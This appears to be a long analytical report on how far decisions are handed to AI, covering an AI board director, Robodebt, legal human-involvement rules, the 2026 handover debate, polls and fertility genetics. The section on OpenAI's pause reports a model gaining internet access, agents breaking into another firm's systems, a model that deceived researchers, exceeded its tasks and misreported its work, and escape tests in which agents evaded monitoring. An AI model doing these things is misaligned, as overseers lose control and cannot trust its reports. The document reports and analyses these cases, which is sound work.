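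### Delegation in other firms

There is less evidence on other companies. In September 2025 Anthropic analysed how businesses used Claude through its programming interface, which lets a firm build the model into its own software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of this use followed automation patterns, and that businesses often delegated whole tasks to Claude. Anthropic and a research partner surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, and over half said they used agents for work beyond chat and single-step tasks.

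These figures are not independent, because they come from a company that sells agents. Delegating a task is also different from delegating a decision. A program that sends Claude ten thousand invoices to sort counts as automation even if a clerk checks every one. A chief executive who asks a chatbot whether to close a factory and follows its advice might be counted as collaborating with AI. To find out who decides, researchers would have to survey people on how often they reject what an agent proposes and whether they could explain why.

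### A seat on the board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, put an AI called SKAI on its board of directors in September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent digital director with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. At SKAI's first meeting, chaired by the prime minister, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

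SKAI has less formal power than the announcement suggests. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI as directors, and counts four of the people, but not SKAI, as independent. The government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses the directors. The fund's account doesn't explain how SKAI's vote counts. If every director has one vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI could change a result only when the seven people split four to three, which is probably rare on a board chaired by the prime minister.

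SKAI could have far more influence through its analysis than through its vote. The board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, and a busy director might well read SKAI's summary of a file instead of the file. One system would then shape all seven human votes. The government would keep formal authority, as well as effective authority over anything it cared enough about to examine for itself. SKAI might in practice settle the other matters, even if its vote never changed a result. Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI as a director in August 2026.

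### A minister and a legislative drafter

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI "minister" called Diella to keep corruption out of public tenders. Diella began as a virtual assistant that helped citizens get documents from a government website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he held the formal authority.

Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step, so Diella received its title before it had the power to make those decisions. Even a system that scored every bid itself would have effective authority only within limits set by others. An official can choose the winner before any bids are scored by writing a requirement that only one company can meet. Diella might make it harder to bribe the people who compare bids, but companies would then have more reason to bribe the people who write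 the requirements.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to draft laws, propose amendments and track how existing laws work in practice. The government expected the office to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. It later announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The country's unelected rulers and ministers still enact the laws, so humans keep this authority, but not democratically.

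Whoever drafts a law has a good deal of effective authority over it. Ministers may argue for a week about whether to fine polluters and never discuss how the draft defines a polluter. Human drafters have always had this influence, but a minister can ask them what they meant, and officials usually read one another's work. If a draft that took ten months now takes three, the government could use the seven months saved to examine it. If the government uses them to enact the law sooner instead, ministers and everyone else have less time to find out what is in it.

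### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use AI, shows how much harm automated decisions can do while officials remain formally responsible. From 2015 the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight.

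The method fails for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. The computer assigned her $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight for six months. The agency then asked her to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, and if she couldn't, it claimed the money back.

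The agency had compared income records before, but its staff used to investigate the mismatches, for example by contacting employers. Dropping most of that work let the agency increase its caseload from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time the government stopped, it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the royal commission on the scheme, reported in 2023 that it had been "neither fair nor legal".

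A minister and a department were answerable for the debts at every stage. People also kept effective authority over the method, because officials had designed it and could have stopped it at any time. But they gave up judging individual cases, where a clerk looking at a payslip would have seen the mistake at once.

Letting people challenge their debts did not restore that judgement. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, but it applied the rulings only to those cases and kept issuing the same kind of debt to other people. It conceded the point only in late 2019, in the Federal Court. It later repaid the money and settled with the victims, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

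Robodebt's error was simple enough for an outsider to explain in a paragraph, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. If an AI weighed hundreds of facts about each person, a tribunal might find it much harder to show what had gone wrong. But a good AI would probably have accounted for the fact that people's incomes vary during the year. The scheme is better evidence of how institutions behave when they want to save money on checking than of what better machines would decide.

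### One conversation at a time

Individuals can also hand over their judgement to AI without any institution asking them to. *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of AI assistants, used an AI classifier to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In an example of the last kind, a user has Claude write a message to her partner and sends it unchanged.

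The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations in this sample), of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 (roughly 700), and of distorted actions in one in 6,000 (roughly 250). Milder cases were more common, at about one conversation in every 50 to 70.

The classifier could usually detect only the potential for harm, because the researchers didn't know what people did after the chat. The study covered only one company's assistant, and some of the researchers worked for that company. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse. Some users who had evidently sent messages the AI wrote regretted it afterwards, but users who had come to hold false beliefs generally stayed satisfied.

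Most of these conversations concerned relationships, health and other private matters, so they are weak evidence of how a cabinet behaves. But officials use the same assistants. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. He kept all his legal authority when he did so, and he may well have ignored the answers. If a leader came to rely on those answers, colleagues and voters would have no record of it.

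### Laws that require a person

Many laws require a human to be involved in a decision, and company law does so most directly. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, so an AI could not sit on a board there. Germany has the same rule for management boards, and Britain requires companies to have at least one human director.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from experts the company has chosen with care. Boards could not function if directors had to redo all that work. The courts have not settled how far this protection covers advice from an AI. If they extended it fully, a director would face less legal risk by approving the AI's proposal than by overruling it.

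In 1985, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware's courts held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with hardly any documents. The directors had formal authority, but they used it without informing themselves and so came close to merely ratifying the sale. The ruling alarmed many boards, and the next year the state let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. Nearly all large companies did so. Directors still have a duty to inform themselves, but they face much less risk of personal liability if they neglect it.

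Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or permitted by another law, but even then the person can usually demand that a human review the case.

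The word "solely" seems to let firms avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and rules out token gestures. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled against a similar evasion. A German credit agency had argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that the score counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. It was therefore testing for effective authority, since it considered what determined the outcome regardless of who signed.

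The EU's AI Act tries to protect effective human authority in advance. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, lending or deciding on welfare benefits, must design them so that people can oversee them properly. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

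The AI Act comes close to ordering overseers to exercise judgement, though nobody can be ordered to do that. An overseer with training, authority and a stop button may still approve everything the system recommends. A regulator could check for this by mixing wrong recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many the overseer catches, but the Act doesn't require such a test. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bag.

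California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, which dates from September 2026, raises the same difficulty. How much it protects workers depends on what a manager must do for a decision not to count as the AI's alone. A manager who must read the employee's file and hear his side may well reach her own conclusion, but one who only has to confirm a name on a list adds little protection.

The European and Californian rules mostly protect individuals from decisions about themselves. The GDPR would not stop a central bank from letting an AI set its interest rate, because the rate is not a decision about any particular person. The AI Act exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include mergers. A bank may therefore face stricter rules when it uses AI to refuse a loan than when its board uses AI to decide whether to sell the bank.

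### OpenAI stops for eleven days

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. No law required it to stop. The company had already paused some training that summer because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in testing, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

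People made these important business decisions. OpenAI's leaders had the formal right to stop the training, and it stopped when they used that right. They did this while competing fiercely with Anthropic, which is some evidence against the theory that competition leaves leaders no choice.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after only 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a more capable replacement for the model it had cancelled. The release came days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first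 such rating for a model it had released to the public. OpenAI has accepted a delay of some weeks, but there is no known case of it accepting a year's delay or giving up a lead it could not win back.

Competition may even have favoured the cancellation. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. A bank would not want to buy an agent that opens applications without permission and then misreports its work. A company that corrects such faults may gain business as long as customers can notice them. Competition would discourage such corrections if customers could not see the faults, or if the faults made them money, as the cheating in the vending-machine tests did.

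OpenAI also relied on AI to help it decide when it was safe to resume. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. People weighed these results and chose the date to resume, but they would not have known about a route that the agents had missed or concealed.

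Outsiders could confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

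Anthropic did not slow down enough for the pause to become industry-wide. On 12 September, in the middle of METR's review, Amodei called for the whole industry to pace itself, but METR still found the company moving at about twice its old speed. In its September post, Anthropic said it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on a slower pace. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. Both companies' leaders could stop their own machines for a few weeks, but each had reason to doubt that the other would join a longer pause.

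## What AI leaders, researchers and the public say

In the autumn of 2026, people who build and study AI began to argue publicly about whether humans should stay in charge. Their statements are useful evidence of their hopes and expectations, although several of them also had an interest in selling products and embarrassing rivals.

### The November dispute

The argument grew out of an essay and a lecture in October, in which the essayist Scott Alexander defended handing control to AI and OpenAI's Dean Ball, speaking at Harvard, attacked the idea. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if people suffer for it. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think AI systems with the right aims might serve those interests best if they were in control. Ball complained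 that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

The idea that humans will hand control to AI reached a wider audience on 11 November. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at a large company and could see no other future for people once superintelligence exists. He didn't want this future, but he was more afraid that everyone would die.

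Two executives spoke against a handover that month. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference, as Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not accept such a handover. He was responding to news that a mathematician at Anthropic believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Neither named Anthropic as the company he disagreed with.

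In *Scoop*, published in Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) wrote that rival executives were attacking what some people take to be the worldview of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head. Citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, she also reported "a consensus" among "some employees" that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The phrase "some employees" could mean ten people or several hundred.

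Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit printed. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and said turning over governance to AI was a bad idea. Axios told Castro that it stood by the story.

Both accounts could be true. Amodei was describing his own views, while Mills's most striking claim was about his employees. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. An employee could agree with all of this and still hope that people will one day choose to give up their authority, because an AI does not undermine human oversight by accepting authority that people offer it.

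Everyone involved had some reason to speak as they did. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week before, so it would have been risky for Amodei to be seen as wanting to put machines in charge. Altman and Wang compete with him. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately worry that talk of giving up decisions is adding to a public backlash, and Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had just said that God gave dominion over the Earth to people rather than to robots.

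Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Some critics outside the industry made a similar complaint about Wang. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. An executive's promise to stop a specific project on a specific date would be better evidence of their intentions than a statement that people should keep their agency, because breaking the promise would be easy to notice.

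### What Amodei's distinction covers

The case against Amodei rests on remarks he made over several years. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers. In an essay that year, he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Mills, who collected these remarks, also quoted him as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

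She also mentions an Anthropic slide from several years ago, which came out during a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase may have been a joke, and it is poor evidence of what Amodei believes now.

Amodei responds that his critics confuse AI that governs people, which he opposes, with AI that carries out whole tasks, about which he has mixed feelings. He sees a strong case for letting a driverless car drive if it crashes less often than a human driver. But he worries that AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision might improve faster than people can control or adapt to. He also thinks that it may be right to slow or stop some uses if automation destroys jobs too quickly, that researchers can't simply trust an AI's work on AI safety, and that people may prefer to do some things themselves, even badly. He expects governments,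 companies and individual consumers to each settle some of these questions.

Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing works well for his own examples but applies less clearly to setting interest rates. Setting a rate looks like a task if the legislature has already chosen the inflation target, since the AI would only be finding the best way to meet it. But the rate also influences who can afford a mortgage and who loses a job, so the central bank is also governing when it sets one. Amodei could consistently support letting an AI set the rate or leaving the decision to people.

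Business decisions fit the distinction even less well. He objects to AI government because it would replace legitimate democratic processes, but a company's employees and neighbours don't elect its board. If an AI closed a factory, its owners could reasonably see that as a completed task even though people in the town could reasonably say the AI had governed them.

A government could also delegate one task after another until people did little of the governing. Suppose a finance minister lets an AI forecast tax revenue, then estimate the effects of each possible tax, then draft a budget from those estimates. Each is a specific task that Amodei would consider automating. The minister still presents the budget and the legislature still votes on it, but if nobody else can produce a credible alternative, they may only be approving what the AI proposed. His distinction therefore protects officials'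 formal authority better than their actual control over decisions.

The remark about distributing resources is the hardest to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. But he was describing a possible economy rather than recommending one, and he said the AI's judgements could derive from human values. His remark that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy, if an enemy used them first, is easier to explain. It repeats the argument from competition, and he would apparently rather not need such weapons. He adds that he risked Anthropic's future by refusing to let its present models be used for them.

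In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Another commentator found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but wondered what democratic control would mean in practice. The evidence supports Amodei's claim that he has not called for AI to run governments. It is much less clear how much he would let AI decide while people kept the right to govern, and that question matters more.

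### Expecting a handover and wanting one

A person can predict that humans will lose control without wanting it to happen. Reports of the dispute often mixed up what people predicted with what they wanted. The table shows the two separately for some of the people involved.

| Person | What he expects | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI will carry out more and larger tasks by itself | People to govern through democratic processes |
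| Sam Altman | AI could make decisions that people no longer understand or control | People to stay in control |
| Alexandr Wang | People could lose control if the industry stays on its present path | No handover, and more power for everyone over their own lives |
| Dean Ball | Competition could push people aside, but more slowly than many in AI think | People to remain the main actors |
| Elon Musk | Humans will be "like pet Labradors" | Technology that helps human brains keep up, though he may now accept losing |
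| Scott Alexander | A handover may turn out to serve people best | To let a godlike AI choose for humanity, if people are satisfied that its aims are right |
| The lab employee Teslo quotes | A handover once superintelligence exists | Something else, if it were possible |

Musk's position is the least clear. NDTV Profit interprets his comparison of humans to pet dogs as a warning. But Parekh, drawing on a survey of public remarks that Teslo links to, says Musk feared such a future in 2015 and had come to accept it by 2026. Musk now calls humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Yet he has also backed devices that would connect brains to computers, which would make little sense if he were content for people to become pets. Perhaps he thinks that outcome is likely but still wants to make it less so.

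Alexander is the only person in the table who openly favours a handover, provided people first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned, meaning that its aims are the ones they intended. Teslo asks how anyone could establish this. Handing over would be perhaps the most important decision people ever made, and possibly the last in which they had effective authority. They would be making it about a system more persuasive than they are, and they might be unable to correct a mistake.

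An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, makes a different case for handover. Its writer is very worried that AI might permanently fix this century's moral beliefs in place, and that AI systems built only to make profits might take control of most resources. The writer therefore argues that any handover should be to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those depart from current practice. The writer points out that one can accept this advice and still oppose any handover.

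The worry about lasting moral error is serious, since most past societies approved of things that now seem terrible. But building an AI that will reach conclusions people now reject would make Alexander's condition harder to meet, because the AI's disagreement with them would no longer count as a sign that something had gone wrong. If it told a government that its most cherished law was wrong, the government might have no good way to know whether the AI had discovered a moral truth or had a hidden fault.

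Other researchers expect people to lose control without anyone handing it over. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He wants the industry to slow down now. Researchers who surveyed people only on whether AI will end up in control could easily make the serious mistake of counting him as a supporter of handover.

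The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, Castro reports. Ministers could still sign documents, but they would not know enough to judge when to refuse.

The people who make these predictions know a lot about AI but may not know much about institutions. As a reason for caution, Ball told his audience at Harvard that someone who believed five or ten years ago that people would inevitably be pushed aside would probably have predicted, if told what AI can do today, far more unemployment than there is. He admits that he may be wrong. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that if AI companies that run themselves began to beat companies run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

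One of Ball's colleagues at OpenAI, who posts as roon, doubts that principles will decide whether people hand decisions over to AI. He says it is easy to oppose a handover in theory, but organisations that embrace AI have done so well that they keep turning more of their operations over to it, whatever they originally intended. If he is right, an executive who sincerely rejected a handover in November could still approve many small ones over the next few years.

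### How many people in AI safety agree

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people with core jobs inside them. Parekh reports the estimate in those words, but Williams describes it as the share of the community that "supports" handover, which is a stronger claim. The views range from welcoming rule by a benevolent AI to dreading it slightly less than extinction, so the estimate doesn't show how many people favour handover and how many are resigned to it.

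The estimate seems to come from her conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. That is a reasonable way to find out which opinions exist, but a poor way to measure how common they are. In a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin of error for a share *p* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a newcomer asked 50 randomly chosen people and 35 per cent held the view, the true share could easily be anywhere from 22 to 48 per cent. She would need to ask about 350 people to narrow the range to between 30 and 40 per cent. She is also unlikely to get a random sample by talking to whoever she meets. People with startling opinions may be keener to share them with a writer, and she is more likely to remember what they said. It is also unclear who belongs to the "AI safety community", which has no membership list.

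So the number is unreliable, but the impression behind it may be right. Ball told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles. Williams calls it mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has considerable influence in AI safety. These observers all criticize handover and have probably read one another, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Still, Alexander's essay and the man Teslo quotes are evidence that the critics did not invent the idea.

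Teslo says that people close to a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society, and that their belief doesn't guarantee that they are right. She still wants others to take their belief seriously because these people are building the systems.

A February 2026 survey asked people who work on reducing catastrophic risks how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the average was 34 per cent, raised by some very high estimates.

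These probabilities don't measure how many people favour a handover, and someone who answered 90 per cent might strongly oppose one. The question also combines two very different outcomes, so a respondent who expected extinction could have given the same answer as one who expected a comfortable life under AI rule. Someone who hoped for the comfortable life might not have called it disempowerment. The respondents also chose to work on these dangers, presumably because they already thought them large.

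### What Americans told a pollster

Most people have never been asked who should make decisions after superintelligence arrives, but Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, surveyed a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults. Teslo (2026) published the results on 28 November in *Building an unpopular world*. The table uses her summaries, which may differ from the wording respondents saw.

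| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the majorities. Teslo opposes handover and chose which results to emphasise, but the numbers would have to be badly wrong for respondents to have supported it.

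Sixty-eight per cent of respondents want humans to make all major decisions, and 45 per cent said that superintelligent agents should not exist. If the same people answered both questions, at least 23 per cent want humans to make all major decisions but did not say that such agents should not exist. Some of them were probably unsure. The rest seem to want superintelligent help while humans keep the decisions, as most politicians and executives would. Keeping the decisions would get harder as the adviser improved.

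A respondent who wants humans to make all major decisions might be picturing a president who weighs the arguments and chooses, or one who only signs what the AI has prepared. A pollster could learn more by describing a company board that has approved an AI's last 200 proposals without changes, then asking whether people or the AI run the company.

Poll answers also depend on whom AI is compared with. "Humans" might appeal to respondents more than "your member of Congress" or "your manager" would. Someone who wants humans in charge could still expect an AI to be more honest than her own representative. If a pollster asked her to choose between the two, her answer would depend on her opinion of that politician as well as her opinion of AI. Such a poll might find much more support for AI, especially in countries where people think their politicians are corrupt, but it wouldn't show that anyone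 wanted AI to govern permanently. The Blue Rose respondents were all American, and people elsewhere may answer differently.

Teslo thinks people reject these futures because they sense they would lose the influence their work and their place in institutions give them. This is plausible, but many respondents may just want to keep their jobs, a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well. Slightly more respondents opposed a world without work than rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. If a government protected people's jobs, it could probably give AI a good deal of power over budgets and laws before they objected.

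Public opinion can still change what happens. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. If Congress passed the bill and the government could enforce it, American companies would have no superintelligence to hand decisions to. But unlike pushing an imaginary button in a survey, a real ban might lose a respondent's pension fund money or delay a medicine she needs. Her senator would also hear from the companies, and from colleagues who fear that China would go ahead alone. Mowshowitz (*AI #197*, 2026) reports that Amodei has since published his own five-part plan for AI legislation, so members of Congress will have competing proposals to consider.

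People may have more influence where AI affects their daily lives. Castro reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in 2026, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. A town council can refuse planning permission because of such worries, without having any opinion on superintelligence. If enough councils did so, companies would have less computing power to train new models or would have to build abroad, which might give people more time before superintelligence arrives.

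## How fast fertility differences change a population

Polls measure what today's adults want, but the adult population gradually changes because people with some traits have more children than others. The speed of this change depends on how strongly family size correlates with those traits and how closely children resemble their parents.

### The breeder's equation

Suppose a farmer wants heavier sheep and breeds only from animals that weigh 10 kilograms more than the flock's average. Those 10 kilograms are the selection differential, which is the gap between the average of the parents and the average of their whole generation. The lambs won't grow up to be 10 kilograms heavier, because some of their parents' extra weight came from better grazing or luck. How much they gain depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that goes with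 genetic differences. If the heritability of weight is 0.3, the lambs should end up about 3 kilograms heavier:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

This is the breeder's equation. It relies on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve (Houchmandzadeh 2013, *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*). According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, it strictly predicts only the first generation, because selection changes how common each gene variant is. When a trait depends on a huge number of variants with tiny effects, those changes are small, so the equation stays fairly accurate for longer.

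Nobody picks human parents the way a farmer picks sheep, but a selection differential arises whenever people with more of a trait have more or fewer children. To find it, one averages the trait across all adults, counting each adult once for every child, and subtracts the ordinary average. The result equals

correlation between trait and number of children × standard deviation of the trait × relative variation in family size

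where the last term is the standard deviation of the number of children divided by its average.

This example uses invented numbers for a test of mental ability. The correlation between score and number of children is −0.1, the standard deviation of the scores is 15 points, and the standard deviation of family size is 0.7 times its mean. The selection differential is then −0.1 × 15 × 0.7, or about −1.05 points. With a heritability of 0.5, the average score falls by about 0.5 points a generation. With 28-year generations, the fall is about 0.2 points a decade and 1.4 points over 75 years.

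Nobody would notice a fall of 1.4 points in conversation, but it would have a larger effect at the extremes. If the average fell from 100 to 98.6 and the spread stayed the same, the share of people scoring above 130 would fall by a fifth, from about 2.3 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. A finance ministry that recruited only from that group could probably make up the loss by searching more widely.

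The weakest input is heritability, which people often misread. A heritability of 0.5 means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in scores within one population, not that genes produce half of each person's score. It therefore changes with people's circumstances, as *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* explains. It also changes with age. In a group of twins discussed in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, the heritability of cognitive ability rose from 41 per cent at age 9 to 66 per cent at 17. With those values, the example's fall of 0.5 points a generation would be 0.4 or 0.7 points.

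The calculation also assumes that the genetic part of people's scores is as closely tied to family size as the rest, which may not be true. If high scorers had fewer children only because of the part of their scores that came from good schools, the next generation's genes would not change. Researchers now try to measure the genetic change directly for this reason.

### What the Icelandic study measured

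Iceland is a good place to study how fertility differences change a population because its genealogical records are nearly complete. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) combined those records with genetic data on more than 100,000 people. It gave each person a polygenic score, a number that sums many small genetic associations to predict a trait, always imperfectly. The score predicted years of education from about 620,000 genetic markers and explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in education among Icelanders.

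Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, a woman whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and a man had 0.054 fewer. Women averaged 2.84 children, so the difference for them was about 3 per cent. Most of it arose because women with higher scores started their families later. The link between score and family size disappeared when the researchers excluded the 18 per cent of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger.

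Time spent in education explained only part of the pattern. Even among women with only the compulsory ten years of schooling, those with higher scores had fewer children. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score also partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and delay rewards.

They then estimated how fast the average score was falling. A simple comparison of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990 gave a fall of 0.018 standard deviations a decade. This was too high because people with higher scores tended to live longer, so the oldest people still alive to give a sample had unusually high scores for their generation. Among people born from 1940 onwards, few of whom had died, the fall was 0.012.

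As a check, the researchers calculated the change from family sizes alone. Mothers contributed

(0.084 / 2) / 2.84 ≈ 0.015 standard deviations a generation

The effect is halved because a child gets half its genes from each parent. Spread over the mothers' average age at childbirth, 27.5 years, this comes to a fall of 0.0054 standard deviations a decade. Fathers add 0.0033. Kong and colleagues also allowed for people with high scores having children later, which brought the total to 0.0104, and they put the final estimate at about 0.010.

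Over the 80 years of the study, that adds up to 0.08 standard deviations. The average Icelander born in 1990 would rank at about the 47th percentile of those born in 1910, on a score that explains less than 4 per cent of the differences in education. The finding is impressive mainly because researchers could detect such a small change within a lifetime.

### Where 0.3 IQ points a decade comes from

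People who worry about this trend usually quote a different figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, for example, says that researchers measured a decline of about 0.3 IQ points a decade in Iceland. It says a similar rate in the United States would bring the average IQ there to 97.5 by today's standards in 2100, unless environmental gains made up for the decline.

Kong and colleagues calculated their published figure for the decline in IQ from the decline in the polygenic score, rather than measuring it directly. In a separate sample of 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, each additional standard deviation of the score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. A fall of 0.010 standard deviations per decade therefore implies a loss of 0.038 IQ points per decade. At that rate, average IQ would fall by about 0.3 points by 2100.

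To get from 0.038 to 0.3, they allowed for the genetic influences that their score missed. They assumed that all the genetic influences on education together explain 30 per cent of its variation, about eight times as much as the score does. They also assumed that the missing influences affect family size and IQ in the same way as the ones they had measured. The estimate then grows in proportion to the variation explained:

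0.038 × (30 / 3.74) ≈ 0.30 IQ points a decade

The answer depends heavily on the 30 per cent. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pooled twins from 16 countries and found that genetic factors explained 43 per cent of the variation in education. It also cites an estimate of only 12 per cent for all common genetic variants together. The table applies the Icelandic method to each figure.

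| Assumed genetic share of the variation in education | Implied loss of IQ points a decade |
|---|---|
| 3.74%, the score alone | 0.04 |
| 12%, all common variants | 0.12 |
| 30%, the Icelandic assumption | 0.30 |
| 43%, the twin estimate | 0.44 |

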